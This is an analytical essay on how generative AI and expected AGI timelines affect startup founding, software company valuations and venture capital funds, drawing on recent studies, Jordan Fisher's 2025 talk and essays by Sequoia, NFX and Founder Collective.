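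American teams shrank far more than Chinese ones. In Bena and colleagues' data, startups had an average of 4.6 employees at the end of their founding year, and the number fell by nearly a quarter in the exposed categories. One-person startups became much more common in those categories. Growth was strongest outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main centres of venture capital, which suggests that founders need nearby investors less. Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, venture firms with more money in exposed markets made 7% more investments, but their first investment in each company was 12% smaller.

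Some startups have small teams for reasons other than AI. In early 2023, the typical seed-stage startup went from five employees to four, according to PYMNTS. ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few founders could have reorganised a company around it.

AI has also made it much easier to launch a product alone. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of solo founders, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings.

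### The case for starting now

These findings fit the popular argument that AI lets people start companies sooner, with less money, fewer colleagues and less experience. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a bold version of this argument at Startup School 2026, an event held by the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of the talk, quotes him as saying that a coding agent could now build in about seven minutes what took startups in his Y Combinator batch three months. He expects startups founded today to be more valuable than those of the past, and he rejects the fear that anyone who doesn't join a frontier lab will become irrelevant. He also thinks founders can now take on harder projects. Companies working on difficult physical technology used to make up 5% to 10% of a Y Combinator batch, and the share is approaching 25%.

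Altman benefits if people believe him. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. OpenAI collects its fees whether or not those businesses make a profit. When Bena and colleagues looked for evidence of which AI tools startups use internally, OpenAI's products made up 49% of the mentions.

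Even if the seven-minute figure is accurate, building the first version was only a small part of the decade a startup usually takes to reach an exit. If the median time to AGI is five years, cutting three months from those ten years raises the chance of an exit before AGI from 25% to about 26%. The founder gains more from needing less money. If each funding round sells a fifth of the company, raising three rounds instead of four leaves the original owners with 51% instead of 41%.

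Altman would also bet on people who are fluent with AI tools over people with many years of experience, though he thinks business judgement still matters. But Bena and colleagues found that founders in the exposed industries had just as many years of work experience as before. They were less likely to have been managers and more likely to come from jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming. So technical work seems to have become more valuable relative to management, but it isn't clear that experience has become less valuable.

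Zhou and Cohen (2025), in *From Dorm Rooms to Boardrooms*, go further than Altman and argue that it was the best time in a decade for students and recent graduates to start companies. Both work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They acknowledge that the founders of the fastest-growing startups are 45 on average, but they think AI has removed much of the advantage of age. Older software helped people do a job, so its designers had to understand the job well. An AI product often automates a routine task, which a young founder can learn by watching someone or may have done as an intern. Nobody has settled on the best way to build with AI, so a senior engineer's habits are less useful than a willingness to try many things quickly. Large companies are also looking for AI products, so a founder without contacts can get a meeting with a cold email.

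The last of these points was probably the most useful to a founder in early 2025, but it is also the least likely to stay useful. Companies that answer cold emails from one unknown startup will answer them from its rivals too. The point about routine tasks has a similar weakness. If one newcomer can learn a task by watching, so can a hundred others, and customers may soon build software for it themselves.

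Zhou and Cohen end with their email addresses and an invitation to pitch. Their firm invests in many startups, so it gains from having more founders to choose from. Each founder has only one company, so advice that improves a fund's chance of finding a winner can still be bad for most of the people who follow it.

### When entry is cheap for everyone

A founder makes more profit if only their costs fall, but when everyone's costs fall, more people start companies until the extra profit is gone. Under what economists call *free entry*, founders keep entering a market as long as the average entrant expects to earn more than the company costs them, including the pay they give up.

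Suppose one company will win a market and be worth $10 million to its founder, and all entrants are equally likely to win. Before AI, building the product costs $400,000 and the typical founder also gives up $100,000 in pay. AI then cuts the building cost to $25,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to a typical founder | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Founders who enter | 20 | 80 |
| Each founder's chance of winning | 5% | 1.25% |
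| Average winnings | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Average profit | $0 | $0 |

Four times as many people start companies, and the average founder is no better off. If Altman is right that new startups will be more valuable and the prize doubles to $20 million, 160 founders enter and the average profit is still zero. Cheaper entry should therefore produce a surge in new companies whether or not founding pays better than it used to.

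In this example, people with good jobs do worse. A researcher who would give up $300,000 in pay, and whose chance of winning is no better than anyone else's, loses $200,000 on average by entering before AI. Afterwards, the researcher's total cost is $325,000 and the average winnings are $125,000, so the expected loss is still $200,000. Cheaper building doesn't reduce this loss because competition has lowered the average winnings by as much as the costs. It does reduce the risk, since the researcher now stakes less than half as much. That matters to someone who wants to test an idea for a few months and can't afford to lose their savings.

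In real markets, some founders have an advantage, such as customers who trust them, a licence, unusual data or more talent. Cheaper building helps these founders because they can spend less to use that advantage. People who notice an opportunity early can also profit until others arrive, but they may not have long. Bena and colleagues detected extra entry as early as the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

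Companies that supply AI models can take some of the profit too. Among startups whose product depends on generative AI, Bena and colleagues judged that 44% rely heavily on models from outside companies and another 51% rely on them to a meaningful extent. If only a few companies sell the best models, those companies can raise their prices or launch competing products.

### Evidence on survival and earnings

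None of the studies of AI and new firms measures whether founding a company pays better than it did. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who started companies after 2022, including those who failed and went back to a job. They would compare these founders' income from salaries and share sales, minus losses, with the earnings of similar people who never left their jobs. Manso did roughly this for self-employed Americans up to 2012. Chen's list of what the China study still needs begins with the new firms' growth, survival and funding.

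Survival rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A founder may keep a company going for years without making money if it costs almost nothing to run, while a founder who tests an idea cheaply and drops it after three months may have made a good decision. In early evidence from American industries exposed to AI, Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* found that more firms started but the closure rate stayed the same. The data end in the third quarter of 2023, when firms that started after ChatGPT's release were less than a year old.

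The evidence on pay is a little more encouraging. Bena and colleagues found that average earnings at firms less than two years old rose by about 5% in exposed industries. But these are employees' wages, which are a cost to the founder. They also found that founders in these industries were no more likely than before to take a pay cut when they left their jobs. Their data on individual workers come from Revelio Labs, which, according to Gupta and colleagues, estimates salaries from a person's role, seniority, employer and location. If the finding about pay cuts rests on those estimates, it would miss a founder who takes no salary.

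Gupta and colleagues provide the best evidence on startup performance. Startups with more work that AI could do became about 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and 21% more likely to raise venture capital, even as they cut staff. But all of these startups were founded between 2018 and 2021, so they already had products and employees when AI made their work cheaper. Their success shows that AI helped established startups, and perhaps that it made it harder for newcomers to compete with them.

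Startup costs also fell when Amazon's cloud computing service let companies rent computers instead of buying them. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that investors responded by backing more startups, but long-term performance weakened. Gupta and colleagues expect AI to be different because it keeps saving labour as a company grows, whereas cloud computing mainly reduced the cost of getting started.

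Data on exits will take much longer. A company that started in early 2023 is now nearly four years old, and if its founders exit after ten years, they will be paid in 2033. Tax records for 2023 to 2025 could show sooner how much income the first founders of the ChatGPT era have had and how many have gone back to a job.

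## Jordan Fisher's advice to plan for AGI within two years

When software becomes cheaper to write, customers can write their own. Jordan Fisher raised this problem in June 2025 at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, where he asked aspiring founders whether they should start companies at all. Fisher, a former founder, led a team at Anthropic working on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

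Fisher opens the recording, Y Combinator's *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup* (2025), by admitting that he is probably more confused than he has ever been. Predicting technology trends had been one of his strengths, according to Summify's automated summary of the same title. By 2025 he felt he could see only about three weeks ahead, according to *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* (2025), a summary that quotes him at length. Most of the talk consists of questions he couldn't answer, but he was confident that founders should plan for AGI.

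### Two years instead of six months

Fisher wanted founders to plan about two years ahead because he considered it extremely likely that AGI would arrive within the next few years, probably two or three. He thought the common advice to AI startups, to plan products around what models will be able to do in six months, didn't look far enough ahead. He also wanted founders to ask how AGI would change their hiring and sales as well as their product.

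If his estimate means a median of two and a half years, and the chance of AGI is the same each year until it arrives, there is a 13% chance that it arrives within six months. A founder might reasonably ignore that, but the chance within two years is 43%. Many early decisions last at least that long, including the choice of market and the first hires, whose shares usually vest over four years.

On the same timeline, a company with a ten-year horizon has a 6% chance of reaching its exit before AGI, so almost all of its expected value depends on r, the share of its value that survives AGI. If r is one half, its expected value is 53% of what it would be without AGI. *Defensibility*, a company's ability to keep its customers and profits when others can copy its product, therefore matters far more than it would on a long timeline.

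### Customers who build their own software

Fisher pointed out that large companies will have AI agents too, and could use them to evaluate and adopt products much faster. Many founders had counted on these companies' usual slowness in buying new technology to give startups time to establish themselves. Established software companies could use the same agents to improve what they already sell.

Companies might also stop buying software. If an employee can get a working program by describing it to a coding tool such as Claude Code, a company could make all its own software. Fisher's employer sells Claude Code, so it would profit from this. But Fisher also considered the opposite possibility, that once anyone can make an adequate program, customers will expect much better ones and pay for the few that are exceptional.

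Fisher suggested imagining a future model such as GPT-7 and asking whether somebody could recreate the startup by prompting it. A startup that could be recreated this way can still keep some of its value. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for a program that costs the seller $25,000 to supply, leaving a profit of $75,000. With human engineers, the customer would spend $500,000 a year on its own version. AI cuts that to $20,000, but the customer would pay another $30,000 to make somebody else responsible for security and breakdowns. The seller can now charge up to $50,000. Its profit falls to $25,000, so r is one third. If AI also cuts the seller's costs to $10,000, the profit is $40,000 and r is 0.53.

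With a median of two and a half years, a company needs an r of only about 0.29 to do as well as a salaried job that ends when AGI arrives, so this company would pass in both cases. But if a second startup can copy the program and customers trust both equally, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $10,000 and r is close to zero. The seller's profit after AGI therefore depends on customers having a reason to choose it over a rival, as well as a reason not to build the program themselves.

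### Which advantages might last

Trust is one such reason, and Fisher returned to it throughout the talk. He was fairly comfortable with AI generating a screen layout for each user on demand. He was less comfortable with letting it rewrite the parts of a program that handle the database, because the models of 2025 weren't reliable enough. He also expected demand for agents that work for days without anyone checking them, but customers will pay for these agents only if they stay under control.

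Customers also have to trust the company behind an agent. In a large company, an employee who sees something wrong can object or go to the press. A startup with three people and many agents has fewer people who might do so, and Fisher thought this could make startups look riskier to large customers. He proposed that companies bind themselves to ongoing audits by a neutral AI, which would delete the data it examined after confirming that the company was keeping its promises.

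Such audits might persuade more customers to buy from startups, but if every startup can get one, audits give none of them an advantage over the others. Years without a serious failure are harder to copy. In the example above, such a record would be worth up to $30,000 per customer per year after AGI. Older companies already have one, and a startup founded two years before AGI would have little time to build it.

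Fisher also recommended working on problems that might stay hard after AGI, such as energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, robotics and computer chips. For these, r could exceed one, because AGI would probably increase the demand for electricity and chips, and power stations would still have to be physically built. But r depends on what the company owns when AGI arrives. A founder who started a chip factory in mid-2025 might have a design, some permits and a building site by mid-2027. Those could be valuable, but much less so than a working factory, and a richer company with AGI could soon acquire the same things.

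Fisher thought that general models had also made private data sets much less useful to startups, because a model trained on most of the internet often does better than one trained on a company's own data. He saw possible exceptions in materials science and chip manufacturing. TSMC, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, have expertise that never reached the internet, and the best models couldn't build an advanced chip factory without it. That expertise should stay valuable until an AI can work it out, which may require slow physical experiments. But both companies date from the 1980s, so they are poor examples of how a newcomer could gain this advantage in two years.

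Some technical advantages are quicker to build. A startup can fine-tune a model for a particular job, or save money by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. These techniques have an r close to zero. Fisher thought they might help for a year or two, until better models made them unnecessary.

The choice between a quick software business and a slow industrial one depends heavily on the timeline. Suppose that without AGI, a software company with an r of 0.1 would be worth $100 million in expectation and an industrial company with an r of 1 would be worth $40 million, both over a ten-year horizon. If the median time to AGI is two and a half years, the software company is worth $16 million and the industrial one is still worth $40 million. If the median is ten years, the software company is worth $55 million. The two are worth the same at a median of about 6.3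 years. Fisher's advice to choose hard problems is therefore good for people who share his timeline, but following it can be expensive for people with longer timelines.

### Growing fast and selling

*Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* quotes Fisher as saying that a founder who only wants to grow fast, "flip the company" and make a quick profit "might not need something long-term defensible". His advice about defensibility was for people who want to build something that lasts through the arrival of AGI. Summify attributes a stronger claim to him, that a plan to increase revenue quickly and sell the company may not work in the long run.

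The model supports this concession even if the company would be worthless after AGI. With a median of two and a half years until AGI, a founder who plans to sell after two years has a 57% chance of selling before it arrives. A buyer with the same timeline would offer less for such a company, so the plan works best when the buyer expects AGI later than the founder does. Fisher's reservations were mainly about what founders should want. He thought this might be the last company many of them would build, and urged them to ask what society needs as well as what people will pay for.

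### The fall in software shares

In early 2026, many investors began to fear that AI would replace traditional software. An equally weighted index of 153 listed enterprise software companies had fallen 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026) ("2026 report on AI trends in enterprise software"). Commentators called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use online by subscription, often with a fee for each *seat*, meaning each employee who uses it.

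A company's share price depends on all the profits investors expect it to make. If nothing else had changed, a 24% fall would make sense for investors who had come to see a 24% chance that software companies would become worthless, or a 48% chance that they would lose half their value. Neither estimate seems absurd for someone who agrees with Fisher about customers but is less sure about the date.

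Most of the fear had faded by the autumn. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) called the sell-off a misguided panic and named Salesforce, Booking and IBM as companies thriving with AI. On 6 October, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that earnings expectations had risen sharply and that several analysts considered the fears largely overstated.

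By early December, Salesforce's shares were still down about 27% for the year. In *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* ("AI software stocks run hot and cold as Wall Street fears for SaaS"), 刘 (2026) compares the quarterly results that Salesforce, Snowflake and C3.ai published on 2 December.

| | Snowflake | Salesforce | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main business | Data storage and computing, priced by use | Software for managing customers, sold by subscription | Ready-made AI applications, now a tool for building them |
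| Quarterly revenue | $1.74 billion | $11.63 billion | $53.2 million |
| Change from a year earlier | +43% | +13% | −29% |
| Largest share-price move that evening | Up over 10% | Down over 10% | Down over 18% |

Salesforce grew about 9%, excluding Informatica, a data company it had bought. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by a third. It also forecast slightly less revenue for the next quarter than analysts expected, although it raised its full-year forecast. C3.ai withdrew its full-year forecast.

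### Whether customers replaced what they bought

If large companies had begun to replace their software on a wide scale, Salesforce would be an obvious company to lose customers, since it sells the kind of application Fisher had in mind. Its revenue is still growing, even without the acquisition. Some customers could be leaving, but revenue would not be growing by 9% if they were leaving in large numbers.

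Snowflake's figures look even better. Its *net revenue retention* rose from 126% to 129% in one quarter, which means that its customers from a year earlier were now spending 29% more in total, even after accounting for those who had left. The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year rose by 32%, to 906.

But these numbers are weak evidence of whether companies are building their own applications. A company that writes its own software still needs somewhere to keep its data, and may need more computing power than before. About 32% of Snowflake's users already work with its coding agent, CoCo. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs Snowflake, argues that what a company can do with AI depends on its data. If he is right, Snowflake could gain customers from the same change that hurts sellers of finished applications.

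Revenue retention can also stay high when customers leave. If a seller lost a tenth of its revenue because customers built replacements, the remaining customers would have to spend 43% more to bring retention to 129%. That is plausible for a business that charges by use when AI is increasing the use, but much harder for one that charges per employee.

C3.ai is the closest of the three to what Fisher described. It was early to sell AI applications to large companies, and it now sells them C3 Code, a tool for building their own. It has made its old applications part of that product and no longer sells them separately. The company evidently expects its customers to build more themselves. But it is small and was losing money, and a 29% fall in revenue could mean that customers built replacements, bought from a competitor or lost interest.

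By December 2026, companies had not abandoned bought software in the way Fisher thought possible, though some were probably building programs they would once have bought. The greater danger to software sellers so far may be that customers need fewer subscriptions. If one agent does the work of five employees, the customer may keep the program but cancel five subscriptions. In July, the research firm Gartner estimated that agents could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, or about a fifth of the total. George Brocklehurst of Gartner doesn't expect SaaS to die, but thinks it will come back in a different form (刘).

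Losing a fifth of revenue can cut profit by much more than a fifth. A company with $100 million in revenue and $75 million in costs makes $25 million. If revenue falls to $80 million and costs stay the same, profit falls by four fifths and r is 0.2. Salesforce and others are trying to avoid this by charging for each conversation or action that an agent completes. This replaces some of the lost revenue, but agents are expensive to run, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs almost nothing. Snowflake's gross margin on its main products fell from 76% to 72.6% in a year, partly because of AI work. Its gross profit on those products still rose by about 39% because sales grew so fast, but a slower-growing company's gross profit could easily fall.

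AI companies are also moving into the software business. OpenAI and Anthropic used to sell software companies access to their models. They now sell coding tools directly to those companies' customers and are expanding into office work. Salesforce has connected some of its sales and marketing functions to ChatGPT, so its customers can use them without opening Salesforce. This may bring Salesforce more business, but OpenAI could come between it and its users. Startups in the same position have less bargaining power than Salesforce does.

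Fisher asked whether it was better to add AI to an existing product or to build a new one around AI. Snowflake has done well with the first approach. Its AI assistant, CoWork, brought in 21% of its new users in the latest quarter, up from 5% the quarter before. C3.ai, which built its business around AI from early on, is shrinking. Two companies can't settle the question, but their results support Fisher's suspicion that having existing customers can be worth more than starting with a new product.

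A good year for sales isn't much evidence about the 2030s. If a company's profits grow by 5% a year forever and investors discount future money by 10% a year, only 9% of the company's value comes from the next two years of profits, and 63% comes from profits more than ten years away. Software companies could therefore report excellent results until AGI arrives and then lose most of their value. The results of 2026 count against the fear that customers would leave quickly, before AGI, but a founder with a ten-year horizon has to worry about what happens later.

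### Fisher's date in December 2026

Two years from Fisher's talk is June 2027, and three years is June 2028. His employer, Anthropic, had given an earlier forecast. In March 2025, it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of this forecast, which it describes as the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knew of.

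Mathematics has come closest to that standard, while ordinary work has lagged behind. GPT-6 Astra had weak results on office processes, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's continuing struggle to run a business among the year's main evidence, along with a surge in AI revenue. An AI that can write a company's software but can't reliably run the business is well short of the AGI that Fisher told founders to plan for.

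June 2027 therefore looks too early, though it is no longer far-fetched. The forecast by Lifland and his co-authors makes the later end of Fisher's range quite plausible, but the expert panel's median is more than two decades later. Treating two years as a deadline was overconfident, but founders who ignored AGI because it was more than six months away were taking a larger risk than most people realised in 2025.

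Someone in Fisher's audience who started a company that month has now run it for eighteen months. By Walker's medians, a typical company from that audience will be around its Series A if AGI arrives between June 2027 and June 2028. The investors in that round will have to decide whether to fund a company they may not be able to sell for years after AGI.

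## How investors with ten-year funds answer the AGI question

In 2025, Ethan Mollick asked investors how they could justify backing a startup with a horizon of five to ten years if they believed AGI was close. According to an automated summary of *Is More Compute the Answer to Model Performance*, a July 2024 episode of the 20VC podcast, he had already said that every startup is implicitly a bet against AGI, and that companies adding little to somebody else's model wouldn't survive if AGI were five years away.

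### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises a new fund every few years. The fund's *limited partners*, the pension funds, endowments and others who supply the money, commit it for about ten years, plus two more for selling whatever is left. According to Wolfe's *Why Most VCs Need AGI to Be Late*, the managers usually invest during the first five years and spend the rest, the harvest period, waiting for exits. Under the standard terms, called "2 and 20", they collect an annual fee of about 2% of the fund and 20% of any profit.

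Suppose a $100 million fund charges $2 million a year in fees for ten years, invests the other $80 million and sells its shares for $240 million. The managers earn $20 million in fees and $28 million as their share of the profit, and the limited partners get back $212 million. If AGI instead makes all the companies worthless at the end of year five, before the fund has sold any shares, the limited partners lose everything they have paid in, but the managers keep $10 million in fees. A manager who privately expects this still earns more by raising the fund than by telling pension funds not to invest.

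The limited partners have much more to lose from a short timeline. If exits would otherwise be spread evenly over years five to ten and the median time to AGI is five years, about 36% of them come before AGI. If the fund's companies are worth nothing after AGI, it would sell its shares for $87 million on average, less than the limited partners paid in, instead of $240 million. With a median of ten years, the average is $143 million.

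Managers therefore have a reason to assume that AGI will come late or change little. Wolfe argues that no pension fund would back a manager who predicted that AGI would ruin most of the portfolio in 2029, so managers describe AGI as a tool their companies will use. Wolfe also thinks this is why investors rarely ask founders what would happen if a $20-a-month model could do everything the company does.

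The incentive is real, but Wolfe, who writes for a directory of AI tools, doesn't quote any managers or pension funds. Some investors discuss the problem openly. When Mitra (2025), in *1Mby1M Virtual Accelerator AI Investor Forum*, asked Daniel Ibri of Mindset Ventures whether AGI could eliminate the exits of today's AI companies, Ibri agreed that it was a threat. He added that companies he had backed four or five years earlier could already lose their value to newer rivals built on AI. Other investors have AGI forecasts that are convenient for their funds. Aubrie Pagano, a guest on Top Traders Unplugged, thinks AGI may be "a full capital cycle or two away" and sees the best opportunities in the period before it arrives.

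### Founder Collective's case for slow adoption

The most direct reply to Mollick is Founder Collective's *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?*, which Wolfe credits to David Frankel, a partner at the firm. Frankel argues that venture capital pays for the adoption of inventions, which takes much longer than inventing them. Smartphones took a decade to reach 70% of Americans. Even if AI research had stopped in 2025, he would have expected its full effects to take at least another ten years.

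He also expects law, energy and human preferences to keep opportunities open. Regulators don't know how to handle AI, so a startup can take legal risks that worry established companies. An energy shortage may bring "a few more decades of relative normalcy". People will still want other people involved in dating, dining and childbirth.

The last argument may well be true, but it does little to justify what venture firms invest in. AI startups received more than 70% of all venture capital in the second quarter of 2026 (Chu, 2026, *The transformation of venture capital for incumbents, entrants, and aspirants*), while restaurants and midwives presumably received very little.

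Slow adoption is a better argument, but it protects a company's income more than its exit price. Suppose AGI arrives in year eight of a company's life, customers take five years to switch to it, and the investors want to sell in year ten. A buyer who understands this will pay for only three more years of profit. If profits would otherwise grow by 5% a year forever and the buyer discounts future money by 10% a year, the company is worth 13% of its normal price. Even if customers take ten years to switch, it is worth only 31%. This is a bigger problem for a venture fund, which depends on the sale, than for a founder who owns a profitable company and can live on its income until customers switch.

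Buyers could fail to see the change coming, or think AGI is further away than it is. An exit depends heavily on what buyers expect, as Founder Collective's own example shows. It invested in the self-driving car company Cruise in 2014, and General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. Frankel mentions Cruise because fully self-driving cars were still out of reach nearly a decade later. The investors still got their exit in two years, because General Motors was paying for technology that took much longer to arrive. Fear can lower prices just as quickly. In early 2026, software share prices fell long before customers left.

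### Independent evidence on adoption

Some people outside venture capital also expect adoption to be slow. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

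Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also want to know how to make the trials faster, for instance by replacing some of them with computer simulations. An investor who relies on trials staying slow is therefore assuming that nobody will succeed at this, though some startups will be trying.

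They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This supports a longer timeline for full AGI and slower adoption of whatever arrives first.

But their argument is about society as a whole, and some products are much easier to replace than a system of clinical trials. A customer can cancel a software subscription at the end of the month, for example. Slow organisations are also slow to buy from startups. If a hospital takes three years to approve a new supplier, its current supplier keeps earning for those three years while the startup waits for its first payment.

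Wolfe objects to Frankel that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, whereas AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. It could move a company's data to a new system and train the staff, but it couldn't grant itself a licence or make a reluctant manager sign the contract. Wolfe's objection is therefore strongest for unregulated office software, which many venture funds have invested in.

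The data so far are mixed. At a discussion hosted by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in September 2026, participants noted that AI revenue had reached $100 billion in four years, while online software had taken 15. They also said that American companies spend an average of only $12 per employee per month on AI, compared with $7,000 at the top 1% of companies (董, in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*, "Top venture investors on how AI changes the logic of investing"). These figures can't both be simple averages across companies, because the top 1% alone would raise the overall average to $70. Perhaps $12 is the median, or the heaviest spenders have few employees. Either way, a few companies have adopted AI far more thoroughly than the rest.

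### Sequoia's case for a larger market

Sequoia Capital, a well-known venture firm, has published two different answers about when AGI will arrive. In December 2025, *AI in 2026* put it in the 2030s at the earliest and called this the new consensus. Soon afterwards, *2026: This is AGI* announced that AGI had arrived. Partners at the firm may disagree, but the definition also changed. The second essay defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and admits that this won't settle any philosophical debates.

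Its main example is an agent that looks for someone to promote a startup's product to software engineers. The agent begins with job titles, finds them uninformative, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have an engaged following and which seem restless in their jobs, then drafts an email to one of them, all in 31 minutes. Such an agent would be useful to a founder, but it is far from AGI in the stricter sense.

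Under Sequoia's definition, Mollick's question is easy to answer, because startups have survived the arrival of agents like this one. The forecast in the same essay makes it harder. If recent trends continue, Sequoia expects that by 2028 agents will reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a full day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century. Agents were already finishing many day-long software tasks by late 2026, so the 2028 date may be too cautious. A fund that starts investing in 2026 will be in its harvest period in 2034, trying to sell companies to buyers who, if the forecast is right, can use an agent to do a year of expert work.

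Sequoia thinks these agents will make startups more valuable, because a startup can sell finished work instead of software that helps people do it. Pat Grady, one of the firm's leaders, explained this to Boston College's investment committee in September 2026. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Grady measures the opportunity against a services market of $10 trillion to $20 trillion rather than the $650 billion software market. *The Rise of AI-Native Services* (Jenkins, 2026) credits Sequoia with an estimate that companies spend about $6 on people and services for every $1 on software. David George of Andreessen Horowitz puts American spending on labour at 40 times spending on software (董).

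Whichever ratio is right, it is based on what customers pay for human work. They will pay much less for AI's work if several companies offer it. If AI did all the work in a $10 trillion market at 5% of the present price, sellers would collect $500 billion, less than the software market today. Customers might buy more at the lower price, as they often do. But the startups need to explain why competition won't push the price down to the cost of running the agent.

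The AI labs' new consulting businesses, which Grady's briefing covered, compete directly with startups that build on the labs' models. But the labs may not end up with most of the profit. *Long AI Short AGI*, an essay from a venture firm, openly bets against the idea that the first lab to reach AGI will capture everything. It points out that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $30 per million tokens (pieces of words) to under $1 in two years. Cheap models let startups keep more of what customers pay them, but their rivals can use the same models.

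Sequoia also depends on slow adoption, even though it says AGI is here. At its conference *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), Grady advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what models can do and how large companies use them. This gap gives a startup something to sell, but the startup's own work helps close it. By the time the investors sell their shares, the company will need customers who stay for some other reason.

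### NFX's case for riskier bets

NFX, which invests in very young companies, accepts the timeline that worries investors most. In its *The Case for Venture Capital in the Age of Superintelligence*, Omri Drory reports hearing at private meetings in San Francisco that AGI could arrive between 2027 and 2029, and that superintelligence would then follow so fast that it would seem to come overnight. Drory concludes that investors should make early bets on ideas that seem impossible today.

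Venture funds make money from a few companies that return 50 or 100 times the investment and make up for the many that fail. Drory expects superintelligence to widen this gap in returns. For example, it would help a company with a promising cancer therapy and ruin one that sells easily copied software.

Greater differences between startups' returns can be good for a fund and bad for most of its founders. Suppose that, without AGI, one startup in 20 would return 50 times the money invested and the others nothing. An investor with enough startups would get back 2.5 times what they put in. Now suppose AGI makes two thirds of the would-be winners worthless and the rest four times as valuable. The average return rises to 3.3 times, but each founder has only one company, and its chance of winning falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 60. Even a fund with 25 companies has only a 34% chance of owning at least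 one winner, down from 72%. A large endowment that invests in dozens of funds may still be happy with the higher average return.

The numbers in that example depend on AGI raising the average value of a startup, which high risk doesn't guarantee. Drory expects AGI to do this by making intelligence abundant and increasing the value of what intelligence can't produce by itself. These things include networks of users, private data, laboratories and factories, regulatory approvals, trusted brands, and things people value because a human made them. NFX says it invests only in companies that have one of these advantages from the first day.

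This is a sensible list, but a new company has little time to build these advantages, as with the ones Jordan Fisher recommended. Drory writes that superintelligence will favour companies that have spent the preceding decade building them, but a startup founded in late 2026 would have one to three years on NFX's own timeline. The argument therefore supports buying shares in established companies at least as well as it supports funding new ones.

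Drory also warns that inflation will reduce the value of uninvested savings, which is a reason to invest but not necessarily in venture capital. Limited partners can instead buy shares in listed chip makers and AI companies, some of which should benefit from AGI, and sell them on any trading day. According to figures cited at the Andreessen Horowitz discussion, the average venture fund of the past decade returned between one and two times its investors' money after fees, which was worse than the stock market. Only 20 of about 3,000 American venture firms had repeatedly tripled their investors' money over twenty years.

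### Where the three firms disagree

The firms all conclude that investors should keep funding startups, but their reasons don't fit together.

| | Founder Collective | Sequoia | NFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of AGI | Possibly soon | Already here, on a loose definition | Perhaps 2027 to 2029 |
| Speed of adoption | A decade or more | Slow enough to leave startups an opening | Very fast once superintelligence arrives |
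| Main opportunity | Helping people adopt AI | Selling finished work | Owning what AI can't copy |

NFX and Frankel can't both be right about how quickly superintelligence will transform each industry. NFX expects rapid change and says founders must secure their position before superintelligence arrives. Frankel promises them a decade of gradual adoption, which would leave years to secure it afterwards. NFX also notes that hospitals, regulators and banks move at human speed. That could make licences valuable, but it conflicts with NFX's expectation of rapid change, because the change won't feel as if it happened overnight in those industries.

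All three firms need founders to bring them deals and limited partners to give them money. NFX follows its essay with an advertisement for a tool that helps founders get meetings with investors, and Founder Collective's reply to Mollick ends with an invitation to get in touch. *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, by McEvoy, Weinberg and Liu, describes Sequoia as "racing to win AI deals" under Grady and Alfred Lin. These interests don't make the firms' arguments wrong, but anyone who had concluded that AGI would wipe out exits would probably have left the business, so a founder who asks venture firms will hear mainly from people who believe it won't.

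Kapoor and colleagues don't need investment deals, so their agreement with Frankel counts for more. But they agree only about the pace of adoption, and they offer no evidence that startups, rather than established companies or AI labs, will profit from that adoption.

### What investors have changed

How venture firms and limited partners use their money may be better evidence of what they believe. If they took short timelines seriously, they might shorten their funds, sell shares earlier or concentrate on companies that AGI would help.

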